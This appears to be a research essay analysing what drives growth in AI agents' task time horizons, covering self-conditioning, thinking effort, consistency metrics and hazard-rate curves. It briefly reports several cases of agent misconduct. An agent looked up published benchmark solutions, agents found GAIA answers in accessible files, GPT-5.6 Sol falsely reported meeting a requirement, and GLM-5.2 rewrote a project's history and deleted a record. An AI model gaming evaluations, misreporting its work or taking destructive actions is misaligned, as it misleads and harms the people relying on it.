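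When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier thinking from its context, success collapsed, although the model and instructions stayed the same. The model apparently needed that thinking. In the running-sum task, by contrast, models did well without their earlier thinking, perhaps because the list of words and the previous total contained everything they needed. Removing earlier thinking is therefore not a general remedy for self-conditioning.

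More thinking also does not always produce better choices. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models at points in long tasks where they had to choose between courses of action. Raising the thinking setting from lowest to highest lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. If thinking helps a lot with bookkeeping but hardly at all with such choices, some of the gains from thinking models could come from better execution.

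But the reply doesn't show how much of METR's trend comes from execution. Thinking models also became better at hard mathematics and programming, where they do have to work out what to do. Since execution and reasoning improved together, a rise in time horizons after thinking models arrived fits either explanation.

### How far a running sum resembles agent work

An agent on a real task would normally write a short program to add up the numbers, and the program would keep the total correctly. Sinha and colleagues answer that programs can't handle every step, because much reasoning is too fuzzy to program and an agent also has to call its tools correctly. That is reasonable, but agents can often avoid the hardest part of the experiment.

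The running sum is also scored differently from most agent tasks. One mistake counts as failure, and the model isn't told that its total is wrong, whereas agents usually get feedback and can try again. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biology, and found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. A formula that counts every mistake as a failure would therefore underestimate how often agents succeed.

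*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) tests something closer to agent work, though it still supplies most of the plan. At each step, the agent saw the current state of its work and a set of possible actions, and had to pick one and make the tool call. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on short workflows failed on longer ones, but models of all three sizes tested did well on the longer workflows when trained at that length. Practice at carrying out long procedures seems to help even when memory is not the obstacle, although picking the right action still takes some reasoning.

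Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had labelled. They counted runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes or misjudged its progress because of them. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). METR's category "repeating failed actions" covers much the same behaviour, which was far rarer in o1, a thinking model, than in GPT-4 1106. Self-conditioning could explain both patterns, but an agent may also repeat a command because it has no better idea.

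Rahman and colleagues give a larger-scale measurement. In their data, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. That ratio can't be read as the size of the self-conditioning effect, because nobody controlled the earlier mistakes, and difficult tasks produce more mistakes throughout. Difficulty alone could produce a ratio of about 7.5. This would happen if all runs were equally long, agents got 1% of steps wrong in nine-tenths of runs and 30% wrong in the rest, and no mistake caused another. A step would then be wrong 23% of the time after a mistake and 3% of the time after a correct step. The measured ratio is higher, and some of it probably reflects mistakes that lead to others.

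*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, which removes differences between tasks. Across 515 model-task pairs, successful runs kept closer to the tools that most successful runs use, with an average overlap of 0.644 compared with 0.585 for failed runs. Each model sometimes succeeded at the task, so its failures did not come from a complete lack of ability, which favours the execution view. However, choosing an unusual tool can be a planning mistake. The successful runs also helped to define which tools were usual, which may account for some of the gap.

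The evidence about where mistakes begin is less favourable to the execution view. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, but most resulted from earlier mistakes. The original mistakes were mainly in reasoning and planning. Human annotators marked which steps were wrong, and a language model then judged what kind of mistake each one was and whether an earlier one had caused it. A second language model agreed with the first moderately well on both questions.

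Wang and colleagues used a language model to label 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and also found that the original faults were mostly wrong decisions or invented facts. Of these faults, 24 arose while an agent was planning and 34 while it was carrying out an operation. But 26 of those 34 concerned the agent's goals, plans or evidence, and only 6 concerned the interface to its tools. An agent can therefore go wrong during execution because it has misunderstood the task. The running sum excludes such misunderstandings by design, so it can show that execution limits a model, but not how often execution makes agents fail.

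## The case that harder steps are the obstacle and better reasoning removes it

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, but it is also more likely to include a step the agent cannot do at all. One of METR's eight-hour tasks requires writing custom code for graphics processors. An agent that can't do this will fail the task every time, however carefully it handles the rest. On this view, time horizons grow because newer models can do steps that older ones could not.

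### Task length as a count of different challenges

Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, sets out a simple version of this account. He treats a task as a random draw of subtasks from a large pool, and the time it takes people as a rough count of the different subtasks in it. The agent can do some subtasks in the pool but not others. The share it cannot yet do is what he calls its hazard rate, a term that more often means the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If that share is *h*, the chance that a task of *n* subtasks contains none that defeat the agent is:

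$$P(\text{success}) = (1-h)^n$$

If 2% of subtasks are beyond the agent, it will succeed on about 36% of tasks with 50 subtasks, since 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36. An agent that can do every subtask but slips at random on 2% of them would have the same success rate, so METR's trend fits both accounts equally well.

The two agents would behave very differently if they could try again, or if the task were repetitive:

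| Chance of success | Random slips on 2% of subtasks | 2% of subtasks beyond the agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at 50 different subtasks | 36% | 36% |
| At least one success in five attempts at the same task | 90% | 36% |
| One attempt, with a second try at each failed subtask | 98% | 36% |
| One attempt at a task that repeats a single subtask 50 times | 36% | 98% |

Retries fix random slips if something reveals which attempts failed, but they don't supply a missing ability. Repeating a subtask within a task hurts only agents that slip, because an agent that can do the subtask once and never slips can do it 50 times. The running-sum experiment was a repetitive task, and models failed at it although they could do each step, which suggests that slips caused the failures.

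Real failures probably come from a mixture of missing abilities and chance. GPT-5 failed some METR tasks every time, which could be because it lacked the necessary abilities or because the tasks were faulty. Its results on other tasks were mixed, so those must involve some chance. Sourbut accepts that some subtasks lie in between. He also counts a subtask as failed only if the agent's retries and repairs don't rescue it, so an agent that got better at recovering from mistakes would also have a lower hazard rate, even if it hadn't learned to do anything new.

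The account also doesn't by itself imply that better reasoning removes hard steps. Sourbut guesses that training data is mostly responsible, because a model is less likely to fail at a subtask if it has seen many similar ones. An agent might learn to write graphics code from thousands of examples, or it might work out how from the documentation, and only the second is reasoning. He admits that his theory doesn't straightforwardly explain why thinking helps, and suggests that thinking makes the difference between failure and success on borderline subtasks by helping the model combine what it knows and choose what to explore.

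### Hard steps in a checkers puzzle

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found direct evidence that difficulty can be concentrated in a few steps. It used a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers sit at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them. The player must swap the two groups by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 195 for *n* = 13.

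The prompt explained how to find a good move, and the models could not use tools. Pushkin and Abbé asked for every move in a separate call that contained only the current board, to keep old mistakes and long histories from interfering. The model had to give the move and the resulting board.

On most steps, the models almost never went wrong. But on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers on each side, and GPT-5.2 was wrong that often with 15. The models mostly had trouble with different steps, so a step's difficulty depended partly on the model.

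Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer works well against random slips, but it makes a consistent mistake more likely. Suppose a model gets a step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority of 11 answers will be right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 answers only about 2% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé continued sampling answers until one was three votes ahead, but this rule has the same weakness.

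Their own method is LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition). The model first predicts the next move several times, and the program accepts the move if all the predictions agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current board and the previous one. The program discards any prediction that contradicts a move it has already accepted, then chooses the next move by vote.

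| Model and checkers per side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle in 96% of runs but the 195-move puzzle in only 20%. If every step had the same error rate, GPT-5.2 would solve the longer puzzle less often. The shorter puzzle must therefore contain steps that GPT-5.2 consistently gets wrong.

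LEAD also solved larger puzzles, with success rates of 76% for o4-mini with 13 checkers on each side and 80% for GPT-5.2 with 17. On o4-mini's 13-checker puzzle, it used nearly five times as many tokens as voting. Combining predictions from different starting boards mattered most. Without it, o4-mini's success on that puzzle fell from 76% to zero, while removing the lookahead lowered it to 28%.

However, GPT-5.2 could do the steps it found hard. It got the hardest step of the 15-checker puzzle right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. It also did better on larger puzzles when it could write as many moves as it wanted and then restart from the board it had reached. Pushkin and Abbé think this is because it often restarted at an easy position, and once it had made a correct move, it tended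 to stay correct. This is the beneficial side of self-conditioning. So a model may fail a step every time it approaches it one way, yet do the same step easily when it approaches it another way.

Most errors in Checkers Jumping were also failures of execution. o4-mini usually chose a legal and sensible move but then wrote the new board incorrectly, for example by dropping one red checker from a long row. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering each checker might prevent such mistakes, which would change the prompt but not the model's reasoning.

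The reverse was true in Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Most of o4-mini's errors were in choosing the move, but they were rare on every step, so voting should remove most of them. Consistent mistakes therefore need not be reasoning mistakes, and reasoning mistakes can be random slips. The checkers results support the idea that a few hard steps limit performance, but not that better reasoning removes them.

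### The same model with more and less thinking

A more direct test of reasoning is to vary how much a model thinks. Many developers let users turn thinking off or choose a level of effort, which changes the amount of thinking but not the model's training. If reasoning gets agents past hard steps, they should complete more long tasks when they think more.

Removing thinking does lower an agent's success rate. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3, whose thinking is fully visible, and deleted its thinking on every turn before it acted. Its success rate fell from 89% to 73% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and from 65% to 56% on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of unfamiliar tools. Deleting only repetition and filler, which made up more than 40% of the thinking, changed the success rate by less than three percentage points on either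 test.

Across four benchmarks, raising Kimi K3's thinking effort from low to high increased its success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%, but going from high to maximum effort brought no measurable improvement.

In a forum discussion of METR's results, one participant remarked that thinking helped OpenAI's models on agentic software tasks but did not seem to help Anthropic's. Data from Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, provide a test of this with newer models. They ran eight models at different effort levels on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks at the command line, and on 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Six of the models had settings for no thinking, low effort and a higher maximum:

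| Model | Terminal-Bench: off / low / highest | SWE-Bench Pro: off / low / highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% / 49% / 71% | 41% / 48% / 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% / 65% / 74% | 52% / 50% / 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% / 76% / 82% | 43% / 59% / 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% / 57% / 75% | 50% / 57% / 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65% / 56% / 70% | 57% / 55% / 73% |
| Inkling | 43% / 31% / 37% | 43% / 25% / 55% |

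"Highest" here means the highest effort level that Sun and colleagues tested. The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from a corrected version that prevents agents from looking up the published solution. In the original version, GPT-5.6 Sol opened that solution on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest, so some of the apparent benefit of thinking may have come from looking up the answer.

The remark holds if we compare the highest effort with no thinking at all. All three OpenAI models improved on both benchmarks, by 9 to 32 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5, the only Anthropic model in the study, improved on neither. But Sonnet 5 gained 18 points on Terminal-Bench between low and highest effort, and in *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort raised task completion for both Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lack of improvement also isn't unique to Anthropic, since Inkling,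 from Thinking Machines Lab, did no better on Terminal-Bench with the most thinking than with none. The samples are small and each agent attempted each task once, so the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's score of 75% is wide, from 65% to 83%.

Turning thinking off also probably removes more reasoning from some models than from others. With thinking off, Sonnet 5 still answered 80% of the problems in a mathematics competition correctly, while GPT-5.6 Terra answered 7%. The most likely explanation is that Sonnet 5 worked through the problems in its visible answers. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues found that on two benchmarks, Kimi K3 wrote about 12 times as much in its visible replies and tool calls with thinking off as at low effort, and more of its interpretation of tool results appeared there.

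An agent can also make up for less thinking by taking more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort. Comparing results with thinking on and off may therefore understate how much an agent depends on reasoning. This could explain why three of the six models did worse on Terminal-Bench at low effort than with thinking off.

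Other studies found little or no benefit:

- *CT0* (2026) compared thinking on and off for two models on 171 parts of cybersecurity challenges. One model solved 97 with thinking and 96 without, and the other solved 93 either way. Each part allowed only five rounds of action, so this says little about long runs.
- In *LOLPlay* (2026), agents played the video game League of Legends, which continues while they think. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort and 6 at high effort, where it took more than twice as long to respond. The study did not isolate the effect of the delay.
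- *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) made agents that serve customers write out their thoughts before every step, and found no consistent improvement.

Thinking can even cause failures. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives an example of an agent that did a calculation in its thinking and got it wrong, though it had correctly used a code tool when thinking was off. In another example, the agent convinced itself that a document was inaccessible and never searched for it.

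If more thinking helps mainly by bringing harder steps within reach, an agent should solve new tasks and rarely fail ones it solved with less thinking. But on Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 solved 69 of the 89 tasks at low effort and 65 at maximum effort. Sun and colleagues' results imply that it solved 75 in at least one of the two settings, so at maximum effort it solved 6 tasks it had failed at low effort and failed 10 it had solved. Chance probably explains much of this, since such reversals were about as common as chance would predict when Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark. Kimi K3 seems able to do many of these tasks, but not every time.

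None of this rules out better reasoning as a cause of METR's trend, because a model can reason better without thinking for longer. With thinking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66% of Terminal-Bench tasks and Luna solved 39%, a difference as large as most of the gains from thinking. Sol may reason better, know more or make fewer slips, but we can't tell which from the success rates.

### Thinking as a source of error recovery

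Even where thinking helps, it may do so by catching mistakes rather than solving harder steps. Zeng and colleagues used a model to sort Kimi K3's thinking into eight kinds of activity, including deriving conclusions from information already at hand, verifying results, and recovering after something went wrong. As effort increased on SWE-bench Verified, the share of thinking devoted to verification grew more than any other. The share devoted to deriving conclusions fell or barely changed on every benchmark. If thinking models work this way, some of the gain that looks like better reasoning comes from error recovery, although repairing a mistake can also take reasoning.

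Shares can be misleading, though, because Kimi K3 wrote 6.6 times as much thinking at maximum effort as at low effort. Even if the share spent on deriving conclusions had halved, the amount would have more than tripled. On the other benchmarks, the largest increase was in finding or interpreting information, which a model may do without having made a mistake.

Sun and colleagues also found that all eight models checked their work more at higher effort on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, both on tasks they passed at low and high effort and on tasks they failed at both. Checking did not always catch the problem. In a task about inserting DNA, GPT-5.6 Sol reported in its highest-effort run that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed the benchmark's own test of that requirement. The low-effort run passed. GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, had to remove sensitive data from a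 software project. At maximum effort, it checked its work more but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it should have kept, while its lower-effort run passed.

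## The objection that consistency has lagged behind accuracy

If agents complete longer tasks because they have become more reliable, they should also get the same result more often when they repeat a task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University found little sign of this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models released over about two years and concluded that accuracy, meaning the average success rate, had risen much faster than reliability. This seems to contradict METR's explanation, but METR probably used "reliability" to mean accuracy on each step, while the Princeton score combines consistency with several other properties. Step accuracy and consistency can even move in opposite directions.

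### Two agents with the same success rate

Two agents could each score 50% on 100 tasks if agent A had an even chance of solving each task and agent B always solved the same 50.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share of tasks passed eight times in a row | 0.4% | 50% |
| Share of tasks passed at least once in eight runs | 99.6% | 50% |

Researchers often call the second row pass^8 and the third pass@8. A's failures look like random slips, while B's look like missing abilities.

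Suppose agent A has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 equally long tasks, while agent B always solves 50 of them and always fails the rest. Either agent's average could rise to 75%, A's by becoming more reliable on every task and B's by learning to solve 25 more. METR's time horizon depends on average success at each task length, so it would rise by the same amount in both cases. The 80% horizon has the same limitation, since an agent can reach 80% by always passing four-fifths of the tasks or by passing each task four times out of five.

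*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) quotes an earlier result for GPT-4o on the retail part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on average but passed only 25% of tasks eight times in a row. That second figure would have been about 2% for an agent with a 61% chance of passing any task on each attempt, and 61% for an agent that always passed the same tasks and always failed the rest.

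Newer models are consistent on some kinds of task and erratic on others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each multi-stage analysis task. In one category, GPT-6 Astra passed each task on all three attempts or on none. GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic in that category and more consistent in another, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse.

Explaining a gain requires comparing results task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, and tests whether the number of successes on each task has changed. A move from "sometimes" to "always" suggests steadier runs, and a move from "never" to "always" suggests a new ability. A move from "never" to "sometimes" could mean either, because an agent that makes fewer slips can also start to solve tasks it used to fail every time.

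### What the Princeton group measured

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that other researchers had found to be faulty. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, simulated tool failures, and changed the format of data such as dates. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer.

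They divided reliability into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, actions and cost | For outcomes, the average of (2*p* − 1)² |
| Robustness | Whether success holds up under changed conditions | Success rate under the change ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)² |
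| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity) |

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent passed a given task, *c* is its stated confidence between 0 and 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Over five runs, a task has an outcome consistency of 1 if the agent passes every time or never, 0.36 if it passes four times, and 0.04 if it passes three times. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

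None of these dimensions measures how often an agent repairs its own mistakes. The nearest is robustness to tool failures, where most models scored close to 1, but the test was mild. The software triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but in the paper's pseudocode it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive retries. Only about 2% of calls would have reached the agent as failures (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

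### How far reliability lagged

In the latest results from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy across the 15 agents ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two recent Gemini models were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

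These results replace those in the February 2026 preprint, where a statistical mistake gave every task with mixed results a consistency of zero, so four passes out of five counted the same as three. Agents could also find some GAIA answers in a file they had access to or on websites that hosted the benchmark. The researchers corrected the formula and blocked access to those answers.

Reliability lags partly because it had less room to improve, since the least accurate agent already had a reliability of 0.69. Between that agent and the one with the highest reliability, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, which is about 70% of the distance to a perfect score. Reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87, about 58% of the distance. By this measure reliability still lags, but by much less than the raw ranges suggest.

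### The consistency score depends on accuracy

Outcome consistency depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. If an agent's average success rate is *A*, its consistency score cannot fall below (2*A* − 1)², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. An agent that fails every task scores 1, the maximum, and one that succeeds 10% of the time scores at least 0.64, while one that succeeds half the time can score as low as zero.

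This matters for METR's explanation, because an agent that does nothing but improve its step accuracy can become less consistent. Take a task of 69 steps in which any slip is fatal:

| Step accuracy | Success rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 0.89 |
| 99% | 50% | 0 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 0.75 |

The agent's step errors have fallen by a factor of 50, yet it scores lower on consistency than it did when it nearly always failed. Consistency can therefore stay flat even when step accuracy improves greatly. The same effect could also help explain why smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task, but smaller models may just fail more tasks on every attempt.

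The predictability score also depends on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a score equal to its success rate. Its score would rise as it solved more tasks, even if it had learned nothing about when it was likely to fail.

One way to adjust for accuracy is to ask how often two runs of the same task disagree, and compare that with an agent that has the same success rate on average but an equal chance on every task. The tracker's consistency scores make this possible:

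| Success rate | Outcome consistency | Two runs disagree | Disagreement if all tasks were equally hard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 13% | 28% | 45% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 28% | 50% | 56% |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 8% | 33% | 24% |

Agent A would have a ratio of 100%, and agent B would have a ratio of 0%. The ratio is between 24% and 36% for the four most accurate agents, and between 34% and 56% for the other eleven. The best agents therefore seem steadier than their accuracy alone would imply. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the tracker weights the two benchmarks equally. It is also only suggestive, because a few faulty tasks that no agent can pass would make a strong agent look more like agent B.

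The researchers' settings may also have hidden some improvement in consistency. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. Thinking models don't offer that setting, so they ran at their defaults. If those defaults add randomness, the comparison makes thinking models look less consistent than they would under equal conditions.

### Longer tasks

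Another reply to the Princeton study is that its tasks are too short to be much evidence about METR's. Agents had 10 minutes for a GAIA task and 5 minutes for a τ-bench task, whereas the recent growth in time horizons is on tasks that take people hours. Better accuracy per step makes little difference on tasks with few steps. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% would increase the success rate on a six-step task only from 94% to 99%.

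Khanal and colleagues tested whether results on short tasks predict results on long ones. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths, from tasks that take a person under five minutes to tasks that take over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 runs. In the basic scaffold, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest.

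Models that scored about the same on short tasks could differ widely on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B passed 74.7% and 75.8% of the shortest tasks, but 54.5% and 34.3% of the longest. Another table in the paper lists 50% and 31% for the longest tasks, but the gap is still about 20 points. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on short tasks, at 94.9%, and came fourth on the longest, at 66.7%.

This supports the reply, though it doesn't show that consistency and accuracy diverge. Khanal and colleagues rank models' "reliability" by average success on the longest tasks, not by the share of tasks a model passes every time. Their measure of variability has much the same problem as the Princeton one. It divides the variance of results on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones, and they take its high values for strong models as a sign of capability. But the variance of pass-or-fail results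 depends heavily on the average. Qwen3 32B passed 72.7% of tasks in the two shorter groups and 48.8% in the two longer ones. Those averages alone predict a variance ratio of 1.26, which is what the paper reports.

Their measure of "meltdowns" is meant to detect runs in which an agent starts looping or acting incoherently. DeepSeek V3, one of the best models on long tasks, had the highest rate, at 19% of the longest tasks. But the measure counts a run only when the variety of tools in the last few calls exceeds a threshold, which in practice requires at least four different tools in about five calls. An agent that kept repeating one failed command, as METR often found GPT-4 1106 doing, would show no variety and so would not be counted.

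The second scaffold let agents save notes and added them to the prompt on every turn. By Khanal and colleagues' count, this lowered partial-credit scores on the longer tasks for six of the ten models and helped none. Two of the six lost only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as a model the researchers classed as unaffected. The largest losses were 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral 24B. Writing and rereading the notes used steps and context, so the result is stronger evidence against this design than against memory in general.

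### Whether splitting a task restores short-task success

Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They calculate that the success rate would then approach that of short tasks, a gain of 13 points for DeepSeek V3 and 41.5 for Qwen3 30B. But the parts' chances of success multiply, as those of steps do, so if each of *n* independent parts succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

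| | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured success on the shortest tasks | 92.9% | 75.8% |
| Measured success on the longest tasks | 79.8% | 34.3% |
| Predicted success with 2 parts | 86% | 57% |
| Predicted success with 4 parts | 74% | 33% |
| Predicted success with 24 parts | 17% | 0.1% |

A two-hour task would have to be split into 24 parts for each to take a human five minutes. Splitting it that finely would make both models do much worse, unless something checked each part and let the agent retry. With a perfect check and one independent retry per part, DeepSeek V3 would reach about 89%, but Qwen3 30B would reach only about 24%, which is less than it achieved without splitting. Retries also work only for failures like agent A's.

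DeepSeek V3 passed about 80% of the longest tasks. By the same arithmetic, it would have passed only 17% if it had a 7% chance of failing in every five minutes of human work. So either its failures on short tasks come mostly from particular tasks it finds hard, or human time overstates how much work the long tasks involve for an agent. Both explanations are plausible. Khanal and colleagues note that some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

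### Counting steps directly

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) avoided that difficulty by setting the number of steps. It covers 10,664 runs by nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on four kinds of artificial task with exact scoring. In the kind most like agent work, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one point at a time, with each point revealing the next.

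Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two steps. At 16 steps, none succeeded more than a third of the time. Qwen2.5-72B passed every run at four steps, 87% at eight and 13% at 16. If its accuracy per step had stayed constant, it would have passed about 76% (0.87 squared) at 16 steps. Judging by the percentages, each result probably comes from only about 15 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

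On the other three kinds of task, Mittal also shortened the history given to the models. Success then fell faster as steps were added, which suggests that a long context was not the main obstacle. The shortened history may also have left out something the models needed.

Mittal's estimate for real benchmarks is less convincing. Mittal projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks from an average step accuracy of 61%, but the simple formula gives about 2% (0.61⁸). Averaging separate projections for strong and weak models could produce a figure as high as 42%, but that average would describe few of the agents.

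Like Khanal and colleagues, Mittal reports average success at each length, and most of the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Both studies show that good results on short tasks can hide poor results on long ones. Neither tracks consistency across generations of models, so they can't show whether it has lagged on long tasks. METR's data could, because METR runs each agent several times on every task. If newer agents pass more tasks of a given length on every run, and get mixed results on fewer, they have become more consistent.

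## What success rates by task length can reveal about the cause

METR's results also show how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Several researchers have inferred from the shape of this decline how agents fail, and therefore what newer agents do better. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because very different kinds of failure can produce the same curve.

### A half-life for agents

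Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed the simplest shape. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, took it from survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail. He suggested that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, is roughly the same for every minute the task would take a human. Success then falls the way a radioactive sample decays, and the agent's 50% time horizon *h* is its half-life:

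$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes. An agent with a 60-minute horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

Agents would behave like this if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task. The formula is the compounding formula for steps, with human minutes in place of steps. By this formula, an agent that can do a day's work half the time would finish a two-day task only a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days.

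Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three consecutive stretches has a 51% chance of completing all three. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He found that his one-parameter exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's two-parameter curve, though he had not yet compared them formally.

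Ord took the fit of a constant hazard rate as indirect evidence that tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent that repaired nine-tenths of its mistakes at every stage of a task would still have a constant hazard rate, only a tenth as high.

### A hazard rate that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution:

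$$S(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}$$

The parameter λ sets the overall level of the hazard rate, and *k* sets how the rate changes as *t* increases. The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimate of *k* was below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption that the hazard rate is constant.

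The two men summarize the models' values differently. Ord describes them as clustered around 0.6, while Hamilton put the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. Both give about 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks. The differences matter most far from the 50% horizon. Under the Weibull curve, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by 0.322 to the power 1/*k*, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would have these results:

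| *k* | 80% horizon | Success on four-hour tasks | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 minutes | 6% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 17 minutes | 9% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 9 minutes | 20% | 9% |
| 0.37 | 3 minutes | 31% | 22% |

A lower Weibull shape parameter, *k*, means better results on long tasks and worse results on short ones. The human data show the same pattern. People completed about half of METR's 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard rate would predict 6% success on 12-hour tasks. They completed more than 20%, and a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.37 predicts 22%.

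As models improved, λ fell but *k* hardly changed. Ord notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a λ close to the human value but a *k* similar to other agents'.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Hamilton suggested that people's lower *k* means they are better at correcting errors, a possibility Ord had also raised in 2025. If so, the fact that agents' *k* has changed little would suggest that recovery had not driven their progress. But a hazard rate can appear to fall even when nobody corrects errors, because METR uses different tasks at each length, comparing success on half-hour tasks with success on other tasks that take an hour.

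Suppose each task has a constant hazard rate, and half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, while the other half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Fall from the previous row, as a share of that row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
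| 30 minutes | 92% | 25% | 58% | 42% |
| 60 minutes | 84% | 6% | 45% | 23% |
| 90 minutes | 77% | 2% | 39% | 13% |
| 120 minutes | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 10% |

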